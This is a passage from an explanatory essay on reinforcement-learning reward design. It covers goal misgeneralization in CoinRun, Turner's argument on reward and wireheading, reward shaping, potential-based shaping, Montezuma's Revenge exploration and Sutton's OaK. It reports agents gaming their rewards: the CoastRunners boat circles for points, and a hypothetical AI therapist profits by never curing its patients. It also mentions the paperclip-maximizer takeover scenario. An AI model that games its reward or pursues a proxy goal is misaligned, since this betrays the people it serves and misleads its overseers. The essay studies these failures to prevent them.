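This is a limit on weighted sums, but a top-level reward does not have to be a weighted sum. It could rate each finished task by the lower of its two marks, and the balanced plan would then get the highest score, 4. Vamplew and colleagues have a better argument about changing priorities. An agent that learns about safety and speed separately can adapt quickly when people decide that safety matters more, while an agent that has only seen the combined number has little information to help it adapt.

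They also argue from biology that animals have separate drives, which work on different time scales. Pain needs an immediate response, for example, while hunger can wait. As Hamidi and Deacon grant, having several drives does not rule out a single combined reward. Vamplew and colleagues add that how an animal trades off its needs depends on its condition, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. But a single reward can also depend on the animal's condition, as it did in the grid worlds.

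Vamplew and colleagues are mainly concerned with safety. They compare the pebble collector to the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity and uses up all resources to make paperclips. They want agents to learn policies for many possible trade-offs, so that people can choose one, review the results and adjust. This could make bad trade-offs easier to notice and correct, though they acknowledge that it might not control a superhuman system. It also would not have helped in CoinRun, which had only one goal and rewarded it correctly.

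### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun from the images on the screen. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else gives a reward. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all of which had the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

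The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the reward only during training. It differs from *reward hacking*, where an agent gets a high reward in a way the designer did not intend, because the CoinRun agent scored poorly on the reward.

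When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels. An agent that ignored the coin completely would have run into it in 55.50% of them. The small difference could mean only that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

The agent had an *actor* that chose actions and a *critic* that estimated value. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right through the wall in all 114 cases. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor did not pursue what the critic rated highest, unlike the agent in the corridor, which chose its actions by value.

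In another experiment, the agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then gave the agent twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. It behaved as if collecting keys were a goal in itself.

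They also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Ulisse Mini and colleagues later studied a similar agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). It had trained with the cheese in various places near the top right. In new mazes it pursued no single goal consistently, sometimes going to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and it was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close. Part of its network tracked the location of the cheese, and the researchers could partly redirect the agent by changing the activity in that part.

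More varied training often helps. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The maze agent, however, kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

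These remedies are easy to apply when the designer already knows what the agent might confuse with the goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a more general method. Ordinary training rewards a high average score, so an agent can do well while failing in the rare levels where its substitute goal does not work. The researchers instead searched for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, and trained the agent on those more often. In simple grid worlds, this made goal misgeneralization less common but did not always prevent it. The method also needs a generator that can produce levels that reveal the problem.

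### What reward strengthens

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner offered an explanation that fits these results. He argues that reward is better understood as a force that changes the agent during training than as the thing a trained agent wants, which is how designers often see it. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded actions, and those computations need not include any thought of reward.

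The usual way of training an actor illustrates the point. In its simplest form, the change to the network's connections is

Δθ ∝ A ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and the *advantage* A is how much better things went than the critic expected. If A is positive, the action becomes more likely in similar states. The reward affects the size and direction of the change, but the network never receives it as an input. The CoinRun agent saw only the screen.

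Suppose the network contains the beginnings of two rules, "go right" and "go to the coin". In the training levels both rules lead to the same place, so the reward can strengthen either one. "Go right" is probably easier to learn, because it doesn't require the agent to recognize a coin. If some levels have the coin in the middle, running past it earns nothing, so training starts to favor "go to the coin".

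Turner's argument also bears on *wireheading*, in which an agent manipulates the reward signal itself instead of pursuing what the signal was meant to track. Turner argues that a reward learner won't necessarily do this, however intelligent it is, though some people expect any sufficiently intelligent one to. An agent that has come to want coins has no obvious reason to seize control of a number in the computer that trained it.

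But an agent could still come to want reward. If it learns how its training works, it may start to choose actions because they will earn reward. The computations behind those choices also come before the reward, so training can strengthen them too. Reward also keeps influencing agents that never stop learning. The corridor agent eventually gave up a goal that no longer earned reward, whereas the CoinRun agent had stopped learning before the researchers moved the coin. Turner's argument therefore shows that an agent trained on reward doesn't necessarily want reward, but we can't use it to predict what a particular agent will want.

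### Why the two games came out differently

AlphaZero's training kept producing positions in which pursuing a substitute goal lost the game. A version that overvalued material would lose to one that gave up a piece to attack the king, and the result would correct its value estimates. Its opponent improved along with it, exposing subtler mistakes. CoinRun's 100,000 training levels had many different enemies and obstacles, but the coin was always at the far right. The number of training situations mattered less than whether they distinguished the real goal from its substitutes.

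AlphaZero also searches through possible future moves before choosing one. If the network underrates a move that forces checkmate, the search can still follow that move to the end of the game and find the win. The network is then trained on the search's choice. The CoinRun agent had no comparable way to check whether running right would lead to the coin. Turner's argument also applies less directly to AlphaZero because its search explicitly compares moves by their predicted effect on the result.

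The comparison isn't entirely fair to the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues tested it in levels that differed from its training in the way that mattered, while AlphaZero played the same game in the match as in training. A comparable test for AlphaZero would change the rules, for example so that the checkmated player wins. The search would score finished games correctly under the new rules, but the old network would direct it toward the wrong positions. Self-play leaves gaps even under the normal rules. Schut and colleagues mention later research suggesting that AlphaZero may be vulnerable to adversarial changes, small changes designed to cause mistakes.

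The CoinRun failure also isn't evidence against top-level reward in particular. Touching a coin is as simple a signal as tasting sugar, and an animal that had always found food on the right could learn to go right too. But an animal with a working sense of taste would notice the missing food and could keep learning. Designers can let an artificial agent keep learning too. *CoinRun* describes an agent that continued training in the new levels without reward information and learned to go for the coin. AlphaZero's safeguards are harder to copy outside games because they depend on exact rules for what each action does and what counts as winning.

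## Rewarding intermediate steps: when it helps and when it defeats the goal

AlphaZero and the CoinRun agent got no reward until the end of the game. Many agents would almost never reach the end by chance, so designers add smaller rewards for steps along the way, such as capturing a piece or getting closer to a door. This method, called *reward shaping*, can greatly reduce the practice an agent needs, but it can also produce an agent that repeats one rewarded step forever and never reaches the goal.

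### A means worth staying for

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states in which a small bonus for the wrong thing makes the agent perform very badly. The common state gives a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with probability ε and otherwise stays. Success takes the agent to the means state, which gives a reward of −1 on arrival and again for every further step the agent stays. From there it can also move on to the end state, which gives a large reward M. After the end state it always returns to the common state.

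If M is 100 and ε is 1%, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. Each round takes an average of 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, so the average reward is 99/102, or about 0.97 per step, which is the most any policy can earn. The worst policy is to go to the means and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose the designer tries to encourage the agent by setting the reward at the means to M/20, or 5, instead of −1. Moving on earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes this reward stays at the means, so its average true reward is −1 per step.

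Even a much smaller reward has this effect. If the means gives a reward of x, staying earns x per step and moving on earns (x + 100)/102, so staying is better once x exceeds 0.99. If ε were 0.1%, the threshold would be about 0.1. A designer who doesn't know how long the agent will be stuck in the common state can't tell whether a particular reward is safe.

Marklund and colleagues call this mistake the *conflation* of reward and value. A reward function r̂ conflates the two if

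c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + βV*

for some β above 0 and up to 1. Here r is the true reward and V* is the value of each state under the best policy, measured by how far future rewards exceed the average. The number β is the degree of conflation. The constants c (which must be positive) and k only rescale and shift the reward, which doesn't change which policy is best.

| State | True reward | Value compared with the common state |
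|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.1 |
| End | 100 | 99.0 |

The means and the end have very different rewards but almost the same value, because an agent at the means is only one step from the end. Mixing a little value into the reward therefore makes the means look much better than it is. With these numbers, a β of just over 2% is enough to make the agent stay at the means. The first theorem shows more generally that, however small the minimum degree of conflation, an agent that maximizes r̂ will earn −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough.

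The theorem applies only to this three-state world, but Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that they expect to cause the same trouble elsewhere. Some states give high reward but can't be visited often, and some high-value states are easy to revisit but give a reward well below average. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose patients practice resisting an urge, such as handwashing, for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward. If the therapist is also rewarded for each short success, it can earn more by repeating the first exercise indefinitely than by curing the patient.

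### Learning the wrong reward from people's choices

A designer can make this mistake without choosing a bonus. Designers often fit a reward function to people's choices instead of writing it by hand, as they do for many language models. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them only for her health but an assistant assumes she enjoys them, it will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

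In the usual method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior. The designer then looks for a reward function that makes their choices likely, assuming that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Marklund and colleagues assume instead that people also think about what happens next, so they judge a clip by its total reward plus the value of the state it ends in.

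If two clips start in the same state and show one step each, the reward for the starting state cancels out, and only the values of the two final states affect the choice. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the fitted "reward" then equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state world with ε at 1%, an agent trained on this fitted reward stays at the means whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer clips, the fitted function mixes reward and value, which can still keep the agent there.

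Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari video games with rewards learned from people. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. In *Private Eye*, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a real learned reward is unlikely to fit their definition exactly, so these cases support the general idea more than the theorem.

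### Credit that the agent has to give back

There is a way to reward intermediate steps without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let the designer give every state a number called its *potential*, Φ(s), which might be higher for states closer to the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

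where γ is the discount. They proved that adding F never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

The reason is that the extra rewards cancel. Over T steps, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the first term on the right approaches zero as the agent takes more steps, and the second is the same whatever the agent does. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

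*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates this with a bicycle on a row of four places, with the goal after the last one. Each step along the row gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. If the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Going forward and back gives a total of 1, and the bicycle can repeat this forever. If the four places instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still gives 2 but a step back gives −4. Going forward and back then gives −2, the same as before the designer added anything.

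The same repair works in the three-state world. Suppose the means has a potential of 5 and the other two states have 0. The agent gains 5 when it arrives at the means, gets nothing extra while it stays there, and loses 5 when it moves on to the end.

| Policy | True average reward | Average if the means gives 5 per step | Average if the means has a potential of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
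| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 5 | −1 |

An agent that gets an ordinary bonus for being at an intermediate step can keep collecting it by staying there. With a potential-based bonus, the agent is rewarded only when it reaches the step, and it loses that reward when it leaves.

This is safe even if the designer estimates the potentials incorrectly. But the agent must lose credit whenever it moves to a state with a lower potential, and the potential must be zero wherever the task can end, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Otherwise an agent might do better by ending the task in a failed state with a high potential. The original reward must also be right, since shaping preserves its mistakes.

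Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer can rule this out only by knowing more about the environment. In the three-state world, for example, a reward of 0.5 at the means is harmless when ε is 1% but disastrous when ε is 0.1%.

Choosing potentials that make learning faster is harder. The ideal potential is the value function. In the corridor from the first section, the rooms A, B and C have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If these are also their potentials, every step toward the goal earns a total reward of 0. Stepping from A into the empty closet, which is worth 0.729 because its only door leads back to A, earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.15. The agent can therefore learn that this step was a mistake immediately, without waiting for values to spread back from the goal. But a designer who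 knows the value function has already solved most of the problem, so in practice designers use a rough guess, such as the distance to the goal. Ng and colleagues found that potentials based on distance or on subgoals could greatly shorten learning.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with the potentials as its value estimates. The potentials therefore act as an initial guess about which states are useful. Experience can correct this guess, but it can't correct an ordinary bonus, which makes a state rewarding in itself. The grid-world creatures' reward for opening boxes was a bonus of this kind, but the researchers had selected it from thousands of alternatives.

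### Bicycles, boats and Dota 2

Designers had learned about this problem from experience. In their 1998 textbook, which Marklund and colleagues quote, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advised against using the reward to teach an agent how to reach its goal. They warned that an agent rewarded for subgoals might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal.

The same year, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm published *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that they first rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that led toward the goal and received no penalty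 on the other half.

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

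DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behavior to a shaping reward that was not potential-based. That is mathematically correct, although OpenAI's researchers hadn't added the targets as hints. The points were the game's own score, and the researchers had assumed that a high score meant finishing the race. A potential based on the boat's progress around the course would have prevented the circling, because the boat would have lost credit on the way back. But the agent would also have needed a reward for finishing, which its reward did not directly include.

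OpenAI Five is a case in which imperfect shaping worked. This system played Dota 2, a computer game in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base. A game takes about 45 minutes, or about 20,000 steps for the agent, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the rewards that the team wrote by hand, including these:

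| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |

Killing an enemy brings gold and experience, which earned so much reward that the team gave the kill itself a negative reward to reduce the total.

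Berner and colleagues modeled these rewards loosely on potentials, but say that the guarantee does not apply. The reward for health resembles a potential, since a hero loses reward when it loses health and earns it back when it recovers. The reward for gold does not, because a hero keeps the reward after spending the gold. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which used a similar reward for a simpler strategy game, notes that agents in both games could earn more reward from other useful behavior than from winning.

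Two other features probably made this less likely in Dota 2. The system subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so two teams that both gathered gold and avoided each other would gain nothing. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by a factor that fell by 40% every ten minutes. After 40 minutes a barracks was worth less than 0.8, while a win was still worth 5. The developers added this factor because heroes grow stronger during a game, so late events would otherwise have dominated training.

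In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI also trained a smaller version that was rewarded only for the result. The researchers were surprised that it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though it needed much more practice than a version also rewarded for intermediate steps. They measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0 and a player rated 8.3 points higher than its opponent wins about 80% of games. The hand-written program scored about 100, the win-only agent 155, and the version that beat the world champions 254. The win-only agent seemed weak early in a game but had learned to coordinate fights near the end.

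Nobody trained the win-only version at full scale, so the gap between 155 and 254 doesn't show how much shaping improves the final result. The experiment shows that rewarding only wins can teach an agent a good deal about a game with 20,000 steps, even without the search that AlphaZero used. Shaping mainly reduced the amount of compute needed for training.

### How much time shaping saves

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, offer a possible explanation of how one result could teach an agent anything about 20,000 steps. They distinguish reward that is sparse because it comes only at the end of a long sequence from reward that is sparse because only a few behaviors earn it. In their mathematical model, an agent chooses a series of movements and gets a high reward only if it finishes close to a target.

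The number of movements hardly affected how long the agent took to learn to hit the target. It only added a shorter phase afterwards, in which the agent straightened its route. The distance to the target mattered far more. On a flat line, when the target is far away, the learning time is roughly proportional to

e^(d²/2) / d²

where d is the agent's initial distance from the target, divided by the effective size of the target. The effective size includes the agent's random exploration, since an agent that varies its movements more will hit the target more often. Increasing d from 4 to 5 makes learning take about fifty times as long. The time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent has to aim.

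This fits the Dota 2 result, because self-play lets even beginners win often, as it did for AlphaZero. By contrast, an agent that has to find one key in a large building may never get any reward. The model is too simple to predict learning times in a real game, because it has separate settings for each movement and its target doesn't react to the agent. Vastola and Rajan also found that learning slows down much less when the agent's situation varies a lot between attempts, because this variation temporarily increases exploration.

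A worked example in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) shows how much added rewards can speed up learning. The size of the problem depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. Without any added reward, learning takes at least 2^n₁ − 1 units of experience on average. With a bonus for exploring, it takes n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2), and with both the bonus and a shaping reward, it takes at most n₁ + n₂ + 2. If both numbers are 20, these come to over a million, 840 and at most 42 units. The shaping reward here is learned from successful attempts, so the exploration bonus is important for reaching the first success.

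In practice, the savings are usually smaller and less reliable. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) compared delayed rewards with shaped rewards that a program had learned from recorded behavior, in 13 test settings. When the recordings showed only random behavior, shaping was better in seven settings, about equal in four and worse in two. When they included some nearly expert attempts, shaping did very well in ten. An earlier study of a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, found that potentials sped up learning only slightly compared with ordinary shaping. Their advantage was that they still worked when the researchers made the extra rewards larger or smaller.

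Since good potentials are hard to write by hand, some researchers have tried to generate them automatically. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) used the agent's own current value estimates as potentials, which sped up training on Atari games. The classical guarantee assumes fixed potentials, so the paper needed a new proof that the agent would still learn the right behavior. This proof covers only agents that store a separate value for each state. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) derives potentials from a model's judgments about which of two images shows more progress. With this method, a mistaken judgment can slow learning, but it can't make a worse policy optimal.

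Recent robotics research often keeps the reward for finishing the task and adds rewards for progress. *DenseReward* (2026) reports results as good as or better than with the success reward alone. *SLOPE* (2026) found that hand-made rewards for stages of a task significantly improved performance, while general encouragement to explore was not enough in complex tasks. With one learning algorithm, however, *AtomicRL* (2026) got better results from rewarding a robot for completed subtasks than from rewarding its progress at every step. Frequent rewards helped most while the robot rarely succeeded. Later they could distract it from finishing the task, so the system gradually reduces them during training.

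## Agents that set their own intermediate goals: Montezuma's Revenge and OaK

In reward shaping, the designer chooses the intermediate steps. Agents can also choose their own, and for years researchers tested ways of doing this on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 Atari game in which the player explores a pyramid. In the first room, the player has to climb down ladders, get past a rolling skull and pick up a key, which earns 100 points. Opening a door with the key earns another 300. Nothing earns points before the key, and most mistakes are fatal, so an agent that presses buttons at random almost never scores.

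### From 0 points to more than 40,000

DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play dozens of Atari games from screen images. It used a neural network to estimate the value of each action and sometimes acted at random to explore. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge because it never found a reward to learn from. Later agents did better by pursuing other goals before they had earned any points.

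| Agent | Year | Average score | What the agent aims for before it finds points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 0 | Nothing |
| Gorila, a DQN spread over many computers | 2015 | 4.16 | Nothing |
| Two-level agent | 2016 | About 400 | Objects on the screen |
| Random network distillation | 2018 | 8,152 | Unfamiliar screens |
| Go-Explore | 2019 | Over 43,000 | Rarely visited places, as starting points |

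The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the later agents trained for far longer. The two-level agent's main training lasted about 2 million steps, while random network distillation used almost 2 billion frames of the game.

In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues split the agent into two levels. The upper level receives the screen image and picks an object, such as a ladder, the key or a door. The lower level then controls the player until it reaches the object or dies. The lower level gets an intrinsic reward of 1 for reaching the object and nothing otherwise, while the upper level learns from the points that the game awards in the meantime. This is *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, in which an agent makes decisions on more than one time scale.

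At first the upper level picked objects at random, so that the lower level could learn to reach some of them. Then both levels learned together. The agent mastered easy targets first, such as the middle ladder, and gradually chose the key more often. Its 400 points equal the value of the key and one door.

A smaller experiment shows why having a goal helps. The agent starts at the second of six places in a row. Moving left always works, but trying to move right takes the agent left half the time. Each attempt ends when the agent reaches the first place, with a reward of 1 if it has visited the sixth place and 0.01 if it hasn't. Ordinary Q-learning learned to collect only the 0.01. The two-level agent, which could choose any place as its goal, averaged 0.13. The best possible average is about 0.21, because even an agent that always tries to move right reaches the sixth place in only one of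 five attempts.

The two-level design also avoids a problem from the previous section, where an agent with a reward learned from people climbed a ladder and stayed on the top rung. The two-level agent's reward for reaching a ladder ends when it gets there, and the upper level then has to choose a more useful goal to earn points. But Kulkarni and colleagues wrote a program to pick out the objects, so the agent did not discover them by itself. They acknowledge that finishing the game would also require a better memory and a way to interrupt an option before it ends.

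If novelty itself earns a reward, the agent doesn't need a list of objects. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI measured novelty with two neural networks, a method they named *random network distillation*. The first network has random connections that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers, f(x). The second network, g, learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens that the agent visits. The intrinsic reward is the remaining error:

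‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

This error is small for familiar screens and larger for unfamiliar ones, such as a new room. The agent received the error as a novelty reward, combined with the points from the game. It averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learner without the novelty reward and about 4,750 for an average human player.

This way of measuring novelty avoids a problem with many earlier curious agents, which got a reward whenever they failed to predict what they would see next. If such an agent finds a television whose remote control switches to one of ten channels at random, it can keep earning reward indefinitely by pressing the button, because even a perfect predictor would guess the next channel correctly only 10% of the time. When Burda and colleagues put such a television in a simulated maze, agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

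The reward in random network distillation depends only on how familiar the current image is, so the ten channels soon stop being rewarding. Pure static, in which no two images are alike, could still keep the agent in front of the screen for longer. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions instead. An agent can't get better at predicting noise, so it earns no reward for watching static.

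Novelty rewards also fade as the agent explores. An agent may use up the novelty rewards near the entrance to a new area, go elsewhere, and later fail to find its way back. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber AI Labs introduced in 2019, records the places it has reached and how it got to them. It shrinks each screen to a small, coarse image so that similar screens count as the same place. It then picks a place from the record, favoring those it has rarely visited, restores the game to that point and explores from there with random actions. Finally, a neural network learns to follow the best routes reliably, even when the game includes some randomness.

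Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and more than 650,000 when the researchers gave it information such as the player's position and the current room. It returned to places it had already reached by restoring the game to an earlier state, which a robot can't do in the real world. A later version learned to travel back to a chosen place without restoring the game.

### One reward and many subproblems

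In all these methods, researchers decided in advance what kind of thing the agent would aim for. Richard Sutton wants agents to work this out themselves. His proposal, OaK, is short for "options and knowledge". It developed from an earlier version that Sutton described in *The FOAK Cycle for Model-based Life-long Learning* as an endless cycle of problems and solutions. OaK keeps a single number as its top reward, a choice Sutton bases on the reward hypothesis, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*.

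Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists five steps, which the agent repeats continually. An OaK agent playing Montezuma's Revenge might go through them like this:

1. *Construct a feature.* A feature is a number that describes one aspect of the situation. The agent combines signals it already has into a new one, such as "holding the key".
2. *Pose a subtask.* The agent sets itself the problem of getting the key.
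3. *Learn an option.* With practice, it learns a way of getting the key and when to stop.
4. *Learn a model of the option.* It learns where the option usually ends and how much reward it collects along the way.
5. *Plan with the model.* "Get the key, then go to the door" is now a plan with two steps instead of hundreds of button presses.

Features that prove useful for planning can then become parts of more abstract features. The example is hypothetical, because Sutton hasn't yet built a full OaK agent. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, he illustrated the idea with a video of a baby moving from one toy to the next, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Sutton argued that the baby must be making up its own problems, because the problems can't all be built in.

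### A bonus for stopping in the right place

An agent could set itself a vast number of subtasks, and most would be useless. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) propose a way to narrow them down. Many earlier methods ignored the main reward while the agent was learning an option. For example, they rewarded it for reaching a doorway as fast as possible, even if the fastest route went through a fire. In a *reward-respecting subtask*, the agent still gets the ordinary reward along the way, plus a bonus for stopping where a chosen feature is high.

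In their method, the value function is a weighted sum of features:

v(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

Here xᵢ(s) is the level of feature i in state s, and wᵢ is how much that feature currently adds to the estimated value. If an option stops after K steps, the agent learns to maximize the average of

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹R_K + γᴷ⁻¹z(S_K)

The R terms are the ordinary rewards, and z is the value of stopping in the final state:

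z(s) = v(s) + (bᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s)

The number bᵢ is the *bonus weight*, one of the highest values that wᵢ reaches over time. The agent therefore learns the option as if the feature were about as valuable as it ever gets. A key may be worth nothing today and a great deal once the agent finds a locked door, so it helps to learn in advance how to get one. Without the bonus, the subtask would be almost the same as the main task, and solving it would add little. A feature whose weight never changes isn't worth a subtask, because the agent can learn its value once.

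Sutton and colleagues tested this in a small grid with two rooms connected by a single opening, called the hallway. The agent starts in one room and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. An area between the start and the hallway gives a reward of -1 for every step inside it. The best route goes around this area and takes 18 steps. With a bonus weight of 1 for the hallway feature, the reward-respecting option learned to go around the area, while a shortest-path option went straight through it.

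The size of the bonus matters because the agent discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so taking longer costs more when the bonus is larger. Suppose the agent can take a safe route of 12 steps or a shortcut of 8 steps, with a penalty of 1 on the third, fourth and fifth steps. If the value of stopping at the hallway is just the bonus weight, the two routes compare like this:

| Bonus weight | Safe route | Shortcut |
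|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −1.98 |
| 10 | 8.95 | 6.41 |
| 100 | 89.53 | 90.30 |

The experiment showed the same pattern. With a bonus weight of 100, the learned option took the shortest path through the penalty area. With a weight of 10, its behavior was in between.

This resembles the trouble with ordinary bonuses in the three-state world, but a bad bonus does much less damage here. After learning its options, the agent plans by repeatedly updating its value estimates:

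V(s) ← maxₒ [r(s, o) + Σ p(s′|s, o)V(s′)]

For each option o, r(s, o) is the ordinary reward it collects on average, and p(s′|s, o) is the chance that it ends in state s′, discounted for the time it takes. Single actions count as very short options. The formula doesn't include the bonus. If an option runs through the penalty area, its model includes the penalties, so the planner can choose a different option.

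In the two-room experiment, planning eventually found the best route with either kind of option. Planning was much faster with the reward-respecting option than with single actions alone. Adding the shortest-path option made planning slower, perhaps because the agent had to consider a fifth choice in every state and that choice was rarely good.

The next experiment had four rooms, a penalty area and unreliable movement, with only a two-thirds chance of moving in the intended direction. Sutton and colleagues compared reward-respecting options for the four hallways with three alternatives:

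- *Shortest-path options* go to a hallway as quickly as possible.
- *Eigenoptions* move the agent along large-scale patterns in how the places connect, regardless of reward.
- *Option-critic* adjusts all its options directly to earn more of the main reward, without giving them separate subtasks.

Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions and option-critic. The poor result for option-critic suggests that following the main reward isn't enough to make an option useful. Option-critic's options worked along the routes it usually took but were often close to random elsewhere in the grid, so they gave the planner little help there.

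Planning with only single actions started slowly but ended slightly ahead of every method that used options. This lead may not mean much, because the measure was the planner's estimate of the starting position's value, and some estimates were higher than any real agent could achieve. Still, the experiment supports the claim that options help an agent find a good plan faster, but it doesn't show that they lead to a better plan.

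### What OaK still lacks

These experiments started at the second step of OaK's cycle, because the researchers supplied the features and chose the hallways. They also ran the other steps one after another, while an OaK agent would have to run all the steps at once. At MIT, Sutton said that OaK still faces two technical problems, generating new features from existing ones and continual learning. Neural networks that keep training on new experience often forget what they learned before, or gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. The Tech quotes Sutton as saying that this problem is the main reason "I can't show you large scale examples" of OaK.

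On July 13, 2026, Sutton announced Oak Lab, a new company with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's goal as an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind *continual backprop*, a training method that regularly resets a few little-used units in a network. But even if forgetting were cured, the agent would still need a way to choose which features to build.

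Sutton was more cautious in a talk in Shanghai a few days after the announcement. He said he could not put OaK into practice yet and that artificial general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026). Oak Lab does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026, so the evidence for OaK consists mostly of experiments on its parts, in worlds as small as the two rooms.

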